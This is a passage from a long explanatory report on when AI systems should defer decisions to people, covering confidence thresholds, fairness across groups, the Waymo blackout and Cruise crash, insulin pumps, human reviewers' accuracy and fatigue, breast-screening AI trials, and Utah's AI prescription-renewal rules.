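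Adjusting the threshold with recent data didn't help. With 15% of predictions declined, the average error was 1.032 stars, compared with 1.028 for a fixed threshold, because the adjustment left the predictions in the same misleading order. All these differences are small, and declining predictions at random also moved the error by up to 0.004 stars, so only the larger changes mean much. The evidence of failure also comes from only one dataset.

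Confidence scores can remain useful after a shift in the data. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested models that outline liver tumours on scans from a different dataset. Ranking the scans by the best model's confidence worked almost as well as ranking them using the correct answers. Using the confidence ranking to defer 30% of the scans reduced complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. But two-thirds of the deferred scans had tumours smaller than 5 ml, so doctors would still have to find most of the small tumours themselves.

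In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model examined images of the digestive tract at a different resolution. Keeping only the most confident 25% of its decisions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%, but the model still found only 61% of the abnormalities among those cases. The paper's figures imply that about 18% of the images the model confidently called normal were abnormal, so the claim that the method reliably picks out normal cases is hard to accept.

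### Unequal effects on different groups

Deferral can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it less accurate for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. A higher confidence threshold could discard the model's correct but less confident answers about these patients and keep its confident errors.

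On a task about hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model declined more photographs. On a language task, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. Jones and colleagues also trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before declining any cases. Declining cases then improved accuracy for every group, though this training requires developers to know which group each case belongs to.

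*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a test on income data in which a model declined its most uncertain cases. The model's false negative rates for white men and Black women still differed by 40 percentage points. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), models are often most uncertain about under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold can widen existing disparities.

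In the renewal service, patients who recently moved to Utah may have short dispensing records, so their requests may be sent to a physician more often. This could help them if the physician reviews their case carefully, or harm them if they run out of tablets while they wait. The company should compare error rates and waiting times between groups, because automated renewals could be equally accurate for each group even if some groups have to wait much more often.

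### Recalibrating, detecting shift and auditing

Recalibration on local data is the easiest remedy, and it would help greatly with a model that outputs 62% when the true probability is 10%. It did little at the eye clinic, where Rothaus and colleagues fitted the threshold to their own patients. The threshold moved from 50 to 48.75, and the AI got one more of the 429 examinations right. Most of its errors came from signs it had missed or underrated, which a new threshold could not correct.

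A separate detector could warn the company when new cases differ from the training data. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* offers some evidence that this is possible. It describes a model that was trained on four of five breast cancer subtypes and was, on average, twice as uncertain about the fifth. But the warning came from the same model that made the predictions, and an average doesn't show how many patients the model would flag. A detector also needs its own information, such as later blood test results at the kidney clinic, just as the braking monitor needed its own lidar.

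Someone has to review a random sample of ordinary-looking cases to find the confident errors among them. At the eye clinic, 25 of the 323 automated decisions were wrong. A random sample of 60 would contain four or five of them on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none.

Rothaus and colleagues re-examined only 25 of the cases on which the AI and the specialist had agreed. The senior specialists changed one of those 25 decisions (4%), but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The study counted almost all the other agreed cases as correct without re-examining them, so it may have missed errors that the AI and the specialist both made.

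Reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's recommendation, as the senior specialists did. The company should also sample more cases from groups where an error would be especially harmful. If 42 of 700 automated renewals are for women who might be pregnant, a random sample of 100 would include only about six of them. Physicians could easily review all 42, and they could still prevent the harm if they did so before the pharmacy released the tablets.

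## Whether the fallback is safer than the recommendation

All five views assume that when a system gives up a decision, whatever happens instead is better. That would be false for the man on metoprolol if the fallback were to issue nothing. The assumption has also proved false for robotaxis and insulin pumps, and in experiments where people took over decisions from an AI system.

### The San Francisco blackout

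On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city were already designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The staff advise the car but do not steer it. It usually drives on after receiving their advice, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

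Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a car that had asked for confirmation stayed where it was until someone answered. The times below come from Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the power company's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025).

| Time | Event |
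|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
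| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of stranded cars, about 1,500. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. The city cannot check how many were due to unanswered requests, because it has no access to the detailed records.

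Emergency dispatchers could call a Waymo hotline, but it became overloaded too. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company had not stopped service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

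In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings partly support this, but Waymo has not said how many involved help from remote staff. The cars probably requested help at the harder intersections, so their success elsewhere doesn't show that they would have crossed those safely without it.

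### When many systems ask for help at once

Waymo had about 70 remote staff for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may be plenty when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because few will need it at the same time, but a blackout can cause hundreds of cars to need help at once.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and ten remote staff. On a normal day, each car sends a request for help every 100 minutes, and answering it takes half a minute. On average, the staff then receive eight requests a minute and are working on four at a time. If the requests are independent, more than ten will be open at once only about 0.3% of the time.

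During a blackout, each moving car might need help every 20 minutes. The 800 cars would make 40 requests a minute, but ten people can answer only 20. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that those still moving make just 20 requests a minute. If there are $n$ cars, each moving car makes $\lambda$ requests a minute, and each of $c$ staff answers $\mu$ requests a minute, the share of cars standing still settles at about

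$$1 - \frac{c\mu}{n\lambda} = 1 - \frac{10 \times 2}{800 \times 0.05} = 50\%.$$

Each request would leave a car stopped for about 20 minutes. The company's records from normal days would not show this, since its staff almost always answered at once. Smaller outages might not reveal the problem either, because the queue keeps growing only when requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

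The stopped cars can also make the shortage worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. He also suspects that robotaxi companies have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many.

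The renewal service could have the same problem. Suppose it receives 33 requests a day and sends 10 to physicians, who have time for 12. If the pharmacy records are unavailable for three days, all 99 requests will need a physician. The physicians can handle 36 of them, which leaves 63. Once the records are back, they have time for only two extra requests a day, so clearing the backlog takes about a month.

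### Changing the rule during an outage

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as having a blackout. A company manager said cars in that region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

In effect, Waymo lowered its threshold for acting alone. This makes sense under the cost rule, since a long queue raises the cost of deferring. In the earlier example with a perfect physician, a queue that raised the cost of a review from 5 to 20 would lower the threshold from 95% to 80%. In the example with 800 cars, letting cars proceed alone in three out of five cases would reduce the requests to 16 a minute, few enough for ten people to answer. The change could still cause crashes if the cars' uncertainty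 was justified, and Waymo has not published figures showing how often it was.

A fix for blackouts doesn't remove other causes that can affect many cars at once. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. The mayor later wrote that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

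Both state regulators, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said after the blackout that they were looking into it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The DMV has since adopted general rules for driverless vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a requirement to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and authority for emergency officials to order vehicles out of an area electronically. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

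The 30-second duty comes from a 2024 state law, so it was not a response to the blackout. A company could also answer every such call on time and still leave its cars waiting for advice. In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones.

### The Cruise pull-over

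During the blackout, cars that stopped in traffic would have done less harm by pulling over, but two years earlier a robotaxi in the same city seriously injured someone by pulling over when it should have stayed still.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. According to their January 2024 report, the robotaxi braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and began to pull over to get the car out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, as Insurance Journal notes.

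Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it to keep them still after a crash like this one. But no single action is right after every crash, since a car stopped in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The car has to identify what happened to choose well, and the Cruise car chose the wrong fallback because it had misidentified the crash. No Simplex guarantee would have covered this case, because nobody could have proved that pulling over was safe with a person under the car.

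When a car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum level of safety for this condition. In his view, a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as highly automated.

### Insulin pumps that hand control back

A person who has to take over many times a day may stop using the system. A hybrid insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the flow of insulin automatically, but the patient still has to enter meals. The FDA approved the first one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It left automatic mode when its sensor readings seemed unreliable, or when it had been giving the highest or lowest permitted dose for several hours. In some cases it gave a fixed, cautious dose for up to 90 minutes before handing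 control to the patient, who might be asleep.

*Six Months of Hybrid Closed Loop in the Real-World* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults who used this pump. The pump was in automatic mode about 65% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. A companion paper by the same group, *Real World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation* (2020), reported that 28 of the 92 had given up automatic mode within six months. Their main complaints were the sensor calibrations, the alarms and the time the system took up.

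Any one of these handovers may have been a sensible precaution, but a patient who turns off automatic mode because of them loses its help during all the hours when it would have worked well. Assessing each handover separately would miss this loss.

Newer pumps require less work from the patient. Tandem's Control-IQ uses a sensor that doesn't need routine finger-prick calibration. If the pump loses the sensor signal, it returns to the patient's usual programmed dose, then resumes automatic control when the signal comes back. In the main trial, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), 112 people used the system, and the median user had automatic control 90% of the time. People in trials get more support than ordinary patients, so the better pump probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

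### How accurate people are on deferred cases

Even when a person answers promptly, the result depends on how well they judge the cases that the AI found difficult. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this by asking people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal.

In past records, individual volunteers had been right about 96.1% of the photographs and the AI about 97.2%. The researchers calculated that deferring just 1% of the photographs to people would make the combination more accurate than either alone. They then showed 198 new participants 80 of the deferred photographs each, with four different messages:

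| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.) Guessing would have given 50%. The participants were new to the task, and the researchers had deliberately chosen photographs that the AI got right only half the time, so the fall from 96% is not a fair measure of how much harder these photographs were. Even so, the volunteers' overall accuracy would be a poor guide to when to defer, as the senior model's overall accuracy was in Shaikh's programming test.

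People and the AI also tended to make the same mistakes. Without seeing its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Human review was therefore less reliable on the photographs where the AI needed correcting.

Seeing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. With equal numbers of each, the average loss was 1.8 points. If these effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would raise average accuracy once the AI was right on more than 63% of the deferred photographs.

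Bondi and colleagues think telling people about the deferral made them concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. They also warn that the best message will probably differ between tasks and levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the messages affected them in slightly different ways. The message is easy to change, so a company could test several versions with its own reviewers.

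### Loan specialists who had nothing to add

People may also do worse than the AI because they have no information that it lacks. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the application. Others also saw either an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment or only whether that estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

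Specialists who were told only whether the estimate was above 50% were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the exact estimate and 6 points over those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact estimate. The simpler signal helps when people give the AI too little weight. A specialist might deny a loan with an estimate of 55% but approve it if told only that the estimate is above 50%, because that message also covers loans with an estimate of 95%.

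The specialists' own judgment did not help predict repayment of these loans once the AI's estimate was known, so the best policy was to follow the AI. The 4-point gain from the best signal closed 40% of the gap to that policy, leaving the specialists about 6 points less accurate than the AI alone.

The AI's accuracy may explain why this result differs from the wildlife experiment, where seeing the AI's answer made people less accurate. The wildlife AI was right on only half of the photographs, by design, whereas the loan AI was better than the specialists. Before a company decides what to show its reviewers, it needs to know how accurate the AI is on the cases they will receive. A bank may still want a person to decide for legal reasons, or because real loan officers can find out things that are not in a simplified application.

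### Reviewers who get tired

A good reviewer can also become less accurate during the day, especially when the system defers many cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their method takes into account how many cases it has already sent to a person before sending another.

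They assume that people improve briefly as they warm up and then become less accurate. After the peak, a person who has handled $\rho$ cases is right with probability

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which half of the decline has happened and $k$ sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, with $k = 0.1$. If a session has 200 cases, the peak comes after 10 deferred cases and the halfway point after 75. The person is then right 85% of the time, and after 100 cases only 72%. If the AI is right on 80% of the hard cases, it should stop deferring them after about 82, even though the person was much better at the start.

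Each deferral makes the person slightly less accurate on later cases. If the hardest cases arrive in the afternoon, the system should save some of the person's attention for them. Zhang and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than earlier ones at every level of coverage they tested.

The tests used simulated people who became tired exactly as the formula predicts, which favours a method designed around that formula. The simulated people were also equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard cases, and they never recovered during a session. Real reviewers take breaks and, as the wildlife experiment showed, make more mistakes on some cases than on others. The experiments show that a system can allow for fatigue if it is given the pattern, but a clinic would have to measure how its own physicians' accuracy changes over the day.

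### What a fallback has to achieve

Designers should test a fallback in the situations that will trigger it. Cruise would have needed to test pulling over after many kinds of collision, including ones the software had misclassified. The San Francisco agencies want robotaxi companies to rehearse emergencies with the city, on paper and, where requested, on the road, and to update their plans as their fleets grow. The renewal service should test the 14-day supply separately for each drug and type of patient, since it suits the man on metoprolol but not the woman on lisinopril.

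The fallback must also be available when many cases need it at once. A company can list the events that would make all its systems defer at the same time, such as a blackout or a failure of the pharmacy records, and calculate how long its staff would take to handle the requests. It should also decide what the system will do if nobody answers. A car could look for a safe place to wait before it requests help, or pull over if it gets no answer within a minute. The renewal service could automatically give the man on metoprolol a short supply if no physician has replied by the time he has three tablets left, and move the woman on lisinopril to the front of the queue.

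The fallback should do no worse than the recommendation it replaces on the same cases, counting the harm from waiting. The company can test this on requests so close to the threshold that either choice is acceptable. It could randomly renew half of these requests and send the other half to physicians, then compare errors, delays and patients' health. If the patients whose requests went to physicians did no better, the system would be deferring too often, and the company should lower the threshold.

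## What breast screening shows about automating the confident cases

When an AI system decides the cases it is most confident about, people have less work but can no longer catch its errors in those cases. Researchers in Germany, Sweden and Spain have measured parts of this trade-off in breast screening, in studies covering about 600,000 women. Screening programmes have a strong reason to reduce radiologists' work. The UK, for example, has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

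*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that most organised European programmes, like the UK's, use double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, a further discussion usually settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some grow after the mammogram and radiologists overlook others, so no programme can avoid them completely. But they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* calls their rate a key indicator of a programme's quality. If the AI misses a cancer in a mammogram that nobody reads, the cancer will be found only as an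 interval cancer or at a later screening.

### How much the AI decides

The German study, PRAIM, left the most decisions to people. Its software labelled low-risk examinations as normal, but two radiologists still read them (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the low-risk examinations instead of two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the trial found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers. The Spanish AITIC trial tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and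 colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

| Study | Who reads low-risk examinations | Change in number of readings | Cancers found per 1,000 women (AI / standard) | Recalls per 1,000 women (AI / standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | None | 6.7 / 5.7 | 37 / 38 |
| MASAI | One radiologist | −44.2% | 6.4 / 5.0 | 21 / 19 |
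| AITIC | Nobody | −63.6% | 7.3 / 6.3 | 55 / 48 |

Screening with AI found more cancers in all three studies, but this does not show that removing readers is harmless. The AI also drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas in the examinations they did read. If this helped them find more additional cancers than were missed among the low-risk examinations, the total would still rise.

### A normal label and a safety net

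In PRAIM, the software labelled about 57% of examinations normal, provided a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%, and gave no prediction for the remaining 42%. In the safety-net cases, the radiologist first read the examination without help. If she saw nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the area and prompted her to look again. She could accept or reject the suggestion.

The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in the group. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other radiologist, who read each examination independently, might have caught some of them.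 The researchers do not yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

The normal label saved time, although radiologists still read the examinations that carried it. They spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination with the label and 67 seconds on one without it. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had labelled normal.

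PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, often after seeing the label in their list. Some used the AI software to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the examinations to correct for these choices.

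Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000 women), but afterwards it had slightly fewer (37.4 against 38.3). The AI group had a higher cancer detection rate both before the correction (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000) and after it (6.7 against 5.7). PRAIM therefore supports the claim that the AI helped find cancers more strongly than the claim that it did so without extra recalls.

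### One radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software, Transpara, scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists made 61,248 readings and found 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 109,692 readings and 262 cancers in the control group.

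The main question was whether more cancers would appear between screenings. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group after at least two years. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so the top of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, and by the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it over the limit.

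The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. Lund University announced 12% fewer, but the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the drop non-significant. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

Gommers and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI, many of the extra ones would presumably have been found at a later screening or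 never.

Screening may save a life by finding a dangerous cancer two years early, but it can also expose a woman to unnecessary treatment for a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Most of the additional invasive cancers in MASAI were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and about half of the increase was high-grade. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it cannot show how many of these cancers the next round would have found anyway.

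MASAI supports removing the second reader from most examinations. It gives no direct evidence about removing both, because a radiologist read every examination. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and less experienced ones might miss more when they read alone.

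### No radiologist for the low-risk examinations

AITIC used the same version of Transpara in a screening unit in Córdoba. Under its AI strategy, examinations with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers applied this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread, reduced the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768, and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading.

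Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, a relative increase of 14.8%. The confidence interval was 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the trial's 5% non-inferiority margin. The trial therefore showed that the increase exceeded the margin, which is a stronger finding than failing to prove non-inferiority.

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. That is close to the usual rate, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. A fixed limit on recalls would rule out the strategy because of the extra recalls, while a cost rule might allow it.

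Nobody could recall the women whose examinations went unread, so the extra recalls must have come from the way radiologists read the other examinations with the AI's help. Earlier simulations had missed this effect. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites one with a similar reduction in workload that predicted 25% fewer false positives. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal in PRAIM, there would have been 15% fewer recalls than in the control group. Like CoDoC's figures for UK screening, these calculations reused decisions that people had made under different conditions.

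The results also depended on the type of image. Of the women in AITIC, 17,333 had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. With two-dimensional images, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall hardly changed, but radiologists still had 65.5% fewer readings to do.

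### The cancers in the unread examinations

Standard double reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found 54 that double reading missed. Eleven of the 24 were in examinations that the AI had scored as low-risk, so nobody would have looked at them under the AI strategy. Two radiologists missed the other 13 despite reading the examinations with AI support. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 11 with the 54. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

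Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread examinations is about one in 1,800. An error limit of 0.1% would allow that, but the 11 were also 4% of all the cancers that either strategy found. The counts also show how much work it took to find them:

| Examinations | Readings | Cancers found | Readings per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, standard double reading | 62,602 | 198 | 316 |
| Scores 8 to 10, double reading with AI support | 22,768 | 228 | 100 |
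| Scores 1 to 7, standard double reading | 39,834 | 11 | 3,621 |

German radiologists spent 39 seconds on an examination labelled normal, so 3,621 readings would take about 39 hours. Reading these examinations also leads to unnecessary recalls. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Finding one cancer might still justify 39 hours of reading in a programme with enough radiologists, but a programme with long waits for biopsies could probably use the time better.

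Having one radiologist read the low-risk examinations would be a compromise. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer in ten of the 11 cases. A single reader would therefore have found about six of the 11 on average, with half as many readings.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. That is about one per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 unread two-dimensional ones. The numbers are small, but a score of 7 seems to mean a different risk for each type of image. A programme could test a lower limit for tomosynthesis, which would leave fewer of those examinations unread.

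### What the paired design protected and what it hid

AITIC could test removing radiologists without putting the women at risk, because every examination also had a standard double reading. The women with the 11 cancers were recalled as usual. AITIC also applied both strategies to the same examinations, so differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison.

But this protection makes it impossible to measure the effect on interval cancers. Once the standard readers had found the 11 cancers, doctors could treat them, so nobody will learn how many would have appeared before the next screening or how far they would have spread. A cancer that both strategies missed counts as a miss for both. The same limit applies to an earlier Swedish paired study, in which AI alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to AuntMinnie.

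If all 11 had become interval cancers, the rate would have risen by 0.35 per 1,000 women screened, as much as MASAI's margin allowed. But some of the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found would probably have become interval cancers under standard reading. The AI strategy could therefore raise or lower the overall number of interval cancers.

The follow-up of interval cancers that Eisemann and colleagues plan for PRAIM after two to three years will not settle this either, because radiologists read every examination in the study. It could show whether finding cancers through the safety net reduced the number of interval cancers, and whether radiologists were right to reject so many alerts.

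### Using the results elsewhere

The evidence for having one radiologist read most examinations is fairly strong, at least for Transpara 1.7 with MASAI's threshold in a Swedish programme. The evidence is weaker for leaving examinations unread by any radiologist, because it comes from a trial at one Spanish unit that excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, notes that the product's US and European approvals cover its use as a reading aid but not autonomous use.

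Other software may perform quite differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined studies of how often AI gives a mammogram with cancer a higher score than one without. The average was about 89%, but the expected range for a new setting was 73% to 96%. The review therefore advises programmes to validate a system locally.

Even a tested system may need a new threshold at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

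A programme also needs enough radiologists for the examinations that the AI cannot handle. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a Scottish study in which 10.4% of the examinations the software received met its exclusion criteria, so it did not read them. A computer fault also kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the software. If the programme had already cut its staff by two-thirds, as AITIC's figures might suggest, those women would have waited much longer for their results.

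Elías-Cabot and colleagues recommend automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before anyone uses it this way, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Reviewing a random sample would have worked at the eye clinic, where 8% of the automated decisions were wrong, but at AITIC's lower error rate a sample of 1,000 unread examinations would probably contain no cancer that two radiologists could find. So the programme would also have to link its unread examinations to cancer records and count the interval cancers.

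To find out whether leaving examinations unread increases interval cancers, researchers would need to randomise women between that strategy and having radiologists read every examination. Such a trial would need roughly half a million women to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, assuming MASAI's margin and interval-cancer rate and no real difference between the strategies. That size is realistic for a national programme, since PRAIM's 12 sites screened about 460,000 women in 20 months.

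## How deployment rules set thresholds and extend authority

A company that sells automated decisions has a financial reason to reduce human checks. Doctronic charges \$4 for a renewal, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, and two minutes of review by a physician paid \$120 an hour would use up that fee. If the checks end too early, patients bear most of the harm. Regulators therefore usually help decide when a system may act alone, and their rules differ widely.

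### Utah's three phases

Utah law does not let software renew prescriptions, but the state can suspend enforcement for companies that want to test AI. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. Doctronic's service opened in January 2026.

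The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of 192 permitted drugs also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The last exclusion cannot be strict, because the memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for patients who take any of three listed drugs: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

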